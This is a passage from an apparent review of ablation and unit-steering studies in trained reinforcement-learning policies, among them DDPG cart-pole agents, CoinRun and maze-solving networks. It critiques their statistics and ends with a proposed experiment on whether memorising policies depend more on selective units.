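| Correlations in the layer | Mean | Variance |
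|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 200 units at +1, 200 at −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 units at +1, 8 at −1, the rest 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 200 units at +0.2, 200 at −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last two rows matter most for the question of selective units. In one, 16 specialised units follow the action perfectly and the others are unrelated to it, so the layer has a few highly selective units. In the other, all 400 units follow the action weakly, so the representation is distributed. Their means and variances are identical, so telling them apart requires the full list of correlations.

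### Weak correlations and good control

In the successful agents, no single unit correlated strongly with the actions over an episode. Each task had its own pattern of weak correlations, and Meyes, Schneider and Meisen examined how the return changed when an ablation disturbed that pattern.

| Task | Correlations after ablation and return |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Stronger correlations mostly went with lower return, with exceptions |
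| Cart-pole balance | Only patterns with a low mean and low variance gave high returns |
| Pendulum swing-up | Stronger correlations went with higher return |

The clearest exception in cart-pole swing-up came from removing units 270 to 289, which lowered the return but left the correlations weak. Weak correlations are therefore not enough for good control, even in this task, where the two usually occur together. In pendulum swing-up, the relationship was reversed.

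Meyes, Schneider and Meisen suggest that controlling a moving cart requires many units to be involved in a general way, whereas the pendulum task requires units with more specific roles. That is possible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, including their rewards and what the policy controls. The study used only one agent per task, so its results can't show which difference matters or whether a second agent for the same task would show the same pattern.

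The tests on classifiers related the damage from removing a unit to its selectivity in the intact network. The table above instead compares the return with the correlations that remain after an ablation, so it gives little evidence about whether the removed units were strongly or weakly correlated with the action beforehand. A policy could depend heavily on strongly correlated units, or not at all, and still produce the cart-pole results.

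### Failure changes the correlations

A failing policy visits different states from a successful one, and this alone can change the correlations. In a hypothetical example, a policy pushes right (+1) whenever the pole leans right and left (−1) whenever it leans left. One of its units outputs 1 when the pole leans more than ten degrees to the right and 0 otherwise.

In a successful episode of 1,000 steps, the pole leans left and right equally often, but leans far to the right on only ten steps. The unit is then active for a share $p = 0.01$ of the episode, always during a push to the right. For a unit like this, the correlation with the action is

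$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \approx 0.10.$$

In a failing episode, the pole swings widely and leans far to the right on 400 steps, so $p = 0.4$ and the correlation is about 0.82. The unit's weights, its response to each state, and the rule that links states to pushes are all unchanged. The correlation rose only because the pole spent its time in different states.

In the real experiment, removing 20 units from the first layer doesn't change how the other 380 respond to any given state, because each unit in a plain fully connected layer computes its output from the previous layer, without input from its neighbours. If the correlations between those 380 units and the action change, it must be because the actions changed, the states changed, or both.

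So failure may cause strong correlations, rather than the reverse. If an ablation makes the cart lurch from side to side, many units will follow the large swings and the return will be low. The opposite result for the pendulum could arise in a similar way. In a successful episode, the pole may stand almost still for most of the 200 steps, so the few steps with a large torque would dominate the calculation. If units follow the torque closely during those steps, success would strengthen the correlations.

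The length of an episode could add to the effect in cart-pole balance. Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* describes a version of that task for MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, but ends early if the pole tilts more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen used the version in Roboschool, a free package. According to OpenAI, eight of Roboschool's environments are retuned alternatives to MuJoCo ones. If Roboschool's balance task ends the same way, a policy that drops the pole produces only a short record.

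Correlations computed from short records are more scattered. If a unit and the action are unrelated and the time steps are independent, the correlation over $n$ steps has a variance of $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.001 for 1,000 steps and 0.053 for 20. A damaged policy that fails after 20 steps would therefore have a much higher variance across its units even if none of them were related to the action. Real time steps are not independent, which raises the variance further. As the pole topples, its tilt grows from step to step, so the corrective push and any unit that responds to tilt would tend to rise or fall together. Early failure could partly explain the finding that only low-variance patterns gave high returns.

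One way to remove this problem is to give the intact and damaged networks the same recorded inputs, as Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) did with a fixed set of images in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. Differences in the output then come only from the missing units. But this method measures changes in single actions. It doesn't show how much those changes would reduce the policy's return, because feedback can correct some of them and amplify others, so a study of policies needs to measure both.

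### Two activation states during balancing

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen also looked at whole layers. For each of the 1,000 time steps in an episode of cart-pole swing-up, they reduced the first layer's 400 activations to one point on a plane, using a method designed to place similar sets of activations close together. The episode then appears as a path through the plane.

For the intact actor, the path followed the stages of the task. It began with the swing-up and jumped to a new region when the cart reached the end of the rail and reversed to absorb the pole's momentum. During balancing, the activations alternated between two tracks, one for each direction of the cart. The tracks merged as the cart and pole became almost still, then separated when the pole began to tip and the cart had to move again. The second layer showed a similar pattern.

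After the damaging ablations, the path left its usual course. In the first-layer failure, from the start it differed slightly, then diverged completely after a short period of stabilising, and the two tracks never appeared. In the second-layer failure, it moved in circles while the pole spun. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen conclude that switching steadily between the two states is necessary for balancing. The plots don't establish this, because a policy that has dropped the pole would not show the activations that go with balancing, whatever caused the drop. Testing necessity would require suppressing the difference between the two states in an intact policy while the pole is upright.

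It may seem odd that two distinct states can indicate the direction of the push when no single unit is strongly correlated with it. But many weak signals can add up to a clear one. Suppose pushes to the left and right are equally common, and each of 400 units has a mean activation that is 0.4 standard deviations higher for one direction than for the other. The correlation of each unit with the direction is only

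$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1}} \approx 0.2.$$

If the rest of the variation is independent across units, adding the units (after reversing the sign of those that prefer the left) separates the two directions by $0.4 \times \sqrt{400} = 8$ standard deviations. The sum would then distinguish the directions almost perfectly, even though each unit alone is a poor guide to the action.

This is the kind of distributed representation that Meyes, Schneider and Meisen describe, in which units contribute only as parts of a larger group. However, the example exaggerates the gain, because the activations of all 400 units depend on the four numbers that Lillicrap and colleagues list for the state of the cart-pole system, so they cannot vary independently. The weak correlations could also have a second explanation. A unit might follow the action closely while the pole is balanced but relate to it differently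 during the swing-up, and a correlation over the whole episode would combine the two relationships. Calculating the correlations separately for each stage would help to decide between these explanations.

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen were surprised that very similar states could produce very different activations. They suggest that the network might respond differently to the same state depending on when in the episode it occurs. A standard DDPG actor can't do this because it has no memory, so the same input always produces the same activations. The two tracks must therefore come from differences in the state. A pole that leans slightly left and one that leans slightly right look almost alike, but they require opposite pushes, so separating them is useful for control. The map may also exaggerate the gap, since methods of this kind preserve which points are neighbours better than the distances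 between groups.

### Windows in an arbitrary order

The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. If someone shuffled the 400 units of the first layer along with their connecting weights, the policy would behave exactly as before, but the window from 270 to 289 would contain different units. Neighbouring units therefore need not have anything in common, and there is no reason to expect the same window to matter in another agent.

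A sliding window is a reasonable way to remove an arbitrary group of units, but it tests only one arrangement. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, a companion study of image classifiers, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) averaged the damage from removing 100 random selections of half the units in a layer. This gives a much better estimate of how well a layer tolerates losses, because the result depends less on which units are neighbours.

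Windows are even less suitable for testing whether selective units matter most. Suppose 20 of the 400 units in a layer are strongly tuned to the action and scattered through the layer. A window of 20 units then contains one of them on average, and about 35% of such windows contain none. Because the windows differ little in how many selective units they remove, even a strong dependence on those units could be hard to detect. At the other end of the range, a window of 360 units removes nearly all the selective units, but also nearly all the others.

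In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the same group removed, one at a time, each of the 20 units in the first layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network no longer recognised 1s. Removing another, which affected many digits, lowered accuracy by 44.5 points. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points. The first of these units seemed to serve a single class, which made it easy to interpret, but it was not especially important. The policy study has no comparable result because it didn't remove units one at a time.

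### How far the result matches the classifier findings

The weak correlations in the successful cart-pole agents fit the classifier finding that good performance doesn't require highly selective units. They are evidence that a policy can work without units that individually follow its actions. But the policy study did not rank units as Morcos and colleagues did, so it does not show that such units are unimportant where they exist. The pendulum result is another reason not to generalize from the cart-pole agents.

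The study also provides no evidence about memorisation, although its background section repeats the merged claim about memorising networks and selective units. The experiment did not compare a memorising policy with a generalising one, and it had no equivalent of shuffling labels. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen also didn't test their agents in new environments, for example with a longer pole or a heavier cart. The returns are closer to training accuracies than to test accuracies, so they do not measure how well the policies would generalise.

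Damaging units also does not directly measure robustness to altered inputs, such as noisy sensor readings. The two kinds of robustness are harder to separate in a policy than in a classifier, because a policy with missing units soon reaches states it may have rarely encountered in training.

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single kind of agent on three control tasks, which strongly limits how far it generalises. They planned to repeat the study with more networks and tasks, and to examine groups of units and how the activation patterns develop during training. Repeated training matters because agents trained by the same method on the same task can differ noticeably in return, and may also differ in how they use their units. In the original DDPG experiments, Lillicrap and colleagues trained five agents per task and rated them on a scale where random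 actions score 0 and a planning program with full knowledge of the physics scores 1. With direct access to positions and velocities, their agents averaged 0.84 on cart-pole swing-up, while the best run reached 1.12. The averages for pendulum swing-up and cart-pole balance were both about 0.95, with best scores of 1.02 and 1.00.

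## Further evidence from trained policies and a test that would match

Researchers other than Meyes, Schneider and Meisen have also removed or overwritten units in policies for robots, simulated driving and simple games. In some of these policies, losing a unit or a group of units disables one skill. Other studies found units that can steer a policy, which is weaker evidence that the policy depends on them.

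### Removing parts of a policy

Lillian and colleagues trained the same robot controller five times from scratch. The robot must move a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. The controller is a network that computes a forward movement, a sideways movement and a rotation from an image of the wire. The researchers divided the 200 units of its last hidden layer into ten groups, zeroed one group at a time, and recorded how the sideways movement and rotation changed on 24 images.

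Removing any one group shifted the movement in a consistent direction regardless of the image, but only a few removals shifted it far. No removal eliminated an action, so no single group was necessary for any action. However, each group is only a tenth of the layer, and the networks had already learned to work with more units missing because they were trained with a dropout rate of 0.2. Lillian and colleagues did not measure how well the damaged controllers could follow a wire.

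They read the consistent shifts as a sign that each group has its own function, but an arbitrary group could also produce them. Activations in this layer are never negative, so a group whose weights towards "left" happen to be mostly positive will push the movement left on nearly every image, and removing it will shift the movement right. They also sorted the 50 groups from the five training runs into six clusters with similar effects, and every cluster contained groups from at least four runs. Chance would produce a similar result, because each cluster contains about eight groups, and eight picked at random from the 50 come from at least four runs about 90% of the time.

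Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found clearer specialisation in networks they had trained to have it. Their policies had two hidden layers of 32 units and moved an agent around a small grid, either to a goal past moving obstacles or to the correct one of two keys. They gave every unit a position in an imaginary layout and added a penalty to the loss:

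$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\left((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\right),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units, $d_{ij}$ is their distance and $d_s$ is a constant. Long connections cost more, so the network keeps few of them. As $\lambda$ increased, the networks separated into modules, each of which controlled movement along one axis.

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its weights with −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional obstacle task, and up and down moves by 95% in the key task. The modules were therefore necessary for normal movement along their axes. Part of the effect comes from the method, though, because a module includes the connections to its own actions, and large negative weights there make those actions unlikely. Zeroing only the hidden units would be a stricter test. Specialisation also lowered the success rate,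 which had fallen by 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks and by less than 1% in the key task by the time modules appeared. Policies trained without the penalty may not specialise in this way.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the removal that comes closest to ablating one selective unit. The paper studies a policy for CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoids buzzsaws and enemies, and collects a coin at the end. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and it selects one of nine actions from a single image.

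They found directions in the third layer that respond to particular objects. To remove a direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Since $Pv = 0$, the next layer receives nothing along $v$. Each direction they removed was nearly aligned with a single feature map, so removing it is almost the same as ablating one unit. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

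| Version (Hilton and colleagues) | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The network needed the buzzsaw direction to handle buzzsaws normally but not to handle other hazards, much like the units in image classifiers whose removal damaged single classes. Removing the direction caused about 39% as many additional failures as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network also had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues chose these directions partly for their influence on the network's estimate of success and did not compare them with less selective directions. Their result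 therefore shows that a policy can depend on a selective unit, but not that selective units matter more than others.

### When single removals mislead

Removing parts of a network one at a time can give the wrong ranking of their importance. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) demonstrated this in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen its connections. The network was not a strong player, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

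One neuron represents taking no action. Removing it hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This connection inhibits the neuron, so without it an input drives the neuron's activation up and the agent does nothing too often. Removing the whole neuron prevents this. Cutting the input as well also prevents it, so a second removal can repair the damage from the first.

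Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed parts in many combinations and computed each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the units in $S$ are intact. For $n$ units, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\right],$$

where the sum covers every possible order $\pi$ of the units, and $S_{\pi,i}$ contains those that come before $i$. It is the average amount that unit $i$ adds to the score. If two units are redundant, so that the score is 100 with either one and 0 with neither, each has a Shapley value of 50, even though removing just one costs nothing.

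By this measure, the no-action neuron was the most important in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, since a network of 19 neurons has more than $10^{17}$ possible orders. They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations among the neurons. Removals that changed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, but these changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. Correlations can therefore appear to confirm a misleading ranking based on single removals.

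### Units that steer

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, overwrote units instead of removing them. Their method pairs a measured property of movement, such as speed or turning rate, with the unit whose activation varies at the most similar frequencies:

1. Run the trained policy for several episodes and record every unit and every movement property over time.
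2. Split each record into short overlapping windows and compute the strength of each frequency in each window.
3. For each property, choose the unit with the smallest total squared difference from it.
4. Use the timing of the two signals to decide whether a positive or negative activation should increase the property.
5. Fix the unit at a value of that sign, with a size found by trial or set by a simple feedback controller.

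Li and colleagues tested this on driving policies with two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained the policies in light traffic and tested them on 20 unfamiliar maps with more cars and with obstacles. Without help, one policy reached its destination in 75% of test episodes. When people could trigger manoeuvres by activating the chosen units, success rose to 95%, and the average cost, which counts collisions, fell from 3.37 to 0.05. They intervened on fewer than three time steps per episode on average. A four-legged robot that could not see its surroundings moved 16.9 metres through obstacles with such help, compared with 6.6 metres without it.

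These units were sufficient for steering, but people decided when to use them, which accounts for much of the improvement. The main experiments did not test the policies with the units removed, so they do not show whether the policies needed them. Step 3 also always selects a unit, even when the best match is poor. Li and colleagues found that one unit's match with the car's speed improved during training as the success rate rose. But they chose the unit for its match at the end of training, which would tend to make earlier matches look worse.

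Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for units that represent a goal. They studied a network with 15 convolutional layers, which another group had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads towards that corner.

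About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 feature maps in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these maps with those from a different maze, then checked the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the second maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The network therefore uses these maps mainly, but not only, for the cheese's position. The average change in action probability over every open square in 30 mazes was small, at 1.26% when the second maze was chosen without regard to the cheese, compared with 0.54% for 11 randomly chosen maps.

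Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, in one of these maps, often drew the policy to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the policy's action probabilities along the route to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one map edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. Editing the 11 maps is enough to partly steer the policy, but the experiments did not test how well it would find the cheese if those maps carried no information.

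### Why steering does not show dependence

A unit can control a policy that doesn't need it. Suppose ten units each output 1 when the policy should turn right and −1 when it should turn left, and the policy turns according to the sign of their sum:

$$a = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{10} h_i\right).$$

Removing one unit does not change any turn, because the other nine still agree. But fixing one unit at 20 keeps the sum at 11 or above, so the policy always turns right. A single unit can therefore control the steering even though the policy does not need it for normal control.

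Conversely, a unit can be necessary but of little use for steering. If one unit encodes the tilt of a balanced pole, removing that unit may make the pole fall, but so would fixing the unit at some other constant.

The maze policy shows a related mismatch between the effects of adding a direction to its activations and subtracting it. Mini and colleagues computed a direction in the whole layer's activations that represents access to the top right corner. Adding it made the policy more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the policy less likely to. For the cheese, they subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting the resulting direction made the policy seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect. Testing only one sign would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

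Ablating a unit only removes information, whereas overwriting it also adds false information. In Soligo and colleagues' three-dimensional task, disabling a module lowered the return by 36% on average, but reversing the signs of its weights lowered it by 73%. For the same reason, the 40% figure for the maze policy probably overstates how many decisions would change if the cheese-tracking maps were silent. A test of whether the policy depends on those maps would need to hold them at a constant value and compare the damage with the damage from silencing 11 other equally active maps.

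### Policies that memorise levels

None of these interventions compares a memorising policy with a generalising one. CoinRun allows that comparison because experimenters can limit the number of training levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two networks at each of seven limits and tested them on training levels and new ones. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per network was interpretable, meaning that it consistently responded to the same objects and affected the network's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table shows averages over both networks and both researchers.

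| Training levels (Hilton and colleagues) | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

The first two columns of results resemble those for image classifiers trained on random or true labels. Training performance is almost the same throughout, while performance on new levels differs greatly. Unlike a classifier trained on random labels, even the 100-level policies completed most new levels, so they had not only memorised the training levels.

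The last column suggests that policies trained on more varied levels develop more interpretable features. But the judgements were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable while the other judged only 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the displays, and they stopped when the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

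Interpretability and selectivity are also different properties. The features of a 100-level network responded to irrelevant background objects. A unit that responds only to the background of one level would be extremely selective, but the researchers would have judged it uninterpretable. The table therefore cannot show whether memorising policies have more or fewer selective units.

### A proposed matched test

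A test that matched the classifier experiments more closely would combine the CoinRun comparison with ablation curves and selectivity scores. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

1. **Train the policies.** Use one architecture and train at least ten networks on each of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 levels. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that every network has trained on the same 100 levels. Leave out dropout and batch normalisation, since both affect tolerance of lost units. Use separate networks for choosing actions and for estimating success. In the 100-level policy, Hilton and colleagues noticed memorisation in the estimate of success, which does not affect the agent's actions after training.
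2. **Equalise training return.** Save every network regularly and use the first version that completes 99% of episodes on the shared 100 levels. Policies with fewer levels may get there sooner, so repeat the comparison after equal amounts of training. In both cases, record the margin between the scores of the two most likely actions, because thin margins alone could make a policy fragile.
3. **Compare ablation curves.** Remove units from each layer in 20 random orders, fixing them at zero and then, as a check, at their means. Run 1,000 episodes at each point on the shared levels, with the same random numbers for every network. If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points.
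4. **Measure selectivity.** Collect a fixed set of images from several policies and from random play, and give the same images to every network. Score each unit for actions, using one separate policy to label the images, and for features such as buzzsaws, enemies, coins and speed. Also score it for the identity of the level, which is the counterpart of a memorised label. With 100 levels the class selectivity index is unreliable, so report informedness and mutual information too. Then remove selective units, singly and in groups, and compare the damage with that from units in the same layer that are active equally often and equally strongly.
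5. **Test unseen levels.** Confirm that the policies differ in generalisation. Then check whether, among networks trained on the same number of levels, a larger area under the ablation curve predicts better results on new levels.

In step 4, taking the labels from a separate policy avoids the built-in link between a network's last layer and its own actions. Three buttons in CoinRun do nothing and should count as one action. Otherwise, a unit that responds whenever the agent should wait would seem to respond to three different actions.

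The most serious confound is recovery from mistakes. A policy that has memorised 100 levels may fail after any unusual move because it reaches a position it has never seen. Its return would then fall quickly under ablation even if its units were no more important than those of other policies. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can measure how often ablation changes the preferred action on the fixed set of images $S$:

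$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi_{\text{ablated}}(a \mid s) \neq \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

Suppose $d$ is 5% for both kinds of policy after removing a fifth of their units, but the 100-level policies then complete 60% of the levels and the 100,000-level policies 90%. The units matter equally for individual actions, but the policies differ in what happens after those actions change. One control is to change 5% of an intact policy's actions at random. If the 100-level policies again drop to about 60%, poor recovery is enough to explain the result. The control is only approximate, because an ablated policy may repeat the same mistake every time it reaches the same place.

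The design tests three claims, which could have different answers.

| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising policies depend more on their units | At similar margins, removing the same share of units changes more actions in the 100-level policies, and their return falls sooner | The same share of actions changes, even if return falls sooner |
| Selective units matter most | Removing selective units does more damage than removing matched units | It does equal or less damage |
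| Memorising policies rely more on selective units | The additional damage from selective units is greater in the 100-level policies | The additional damage is the same or smaller |

The third claim is the merged one that Meyes and colleagues repeat. It could be false even if the first two were true, if removing selective units did the same additional damage in every policy.

A version for the cart-pole task could vary pole length and cart weight instead of levels. But it might not produce any memorising policies, because a single balancing rule may work for many poles. An experimenter would first have to find a range of settings where policies trained on a few settings fail on the rest.

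Of the policy studies described here, Hilton and colleagues' study comes closest to this design. They trained the right range of networks and matched them fairly well on training performance, but did not report ablation curves or a selectivity index. They published the weights, including those of the networks trained on different numbers of levels, so other researchers could try steps 3 to 5 without training anything. Two networks per setting would be too few for a firm answer, and these networks use the same layers to choose actions and estimate success. But they would be enough to find out whether the ablation curves differ noticeably and how much of the difference comes from poor recovery.
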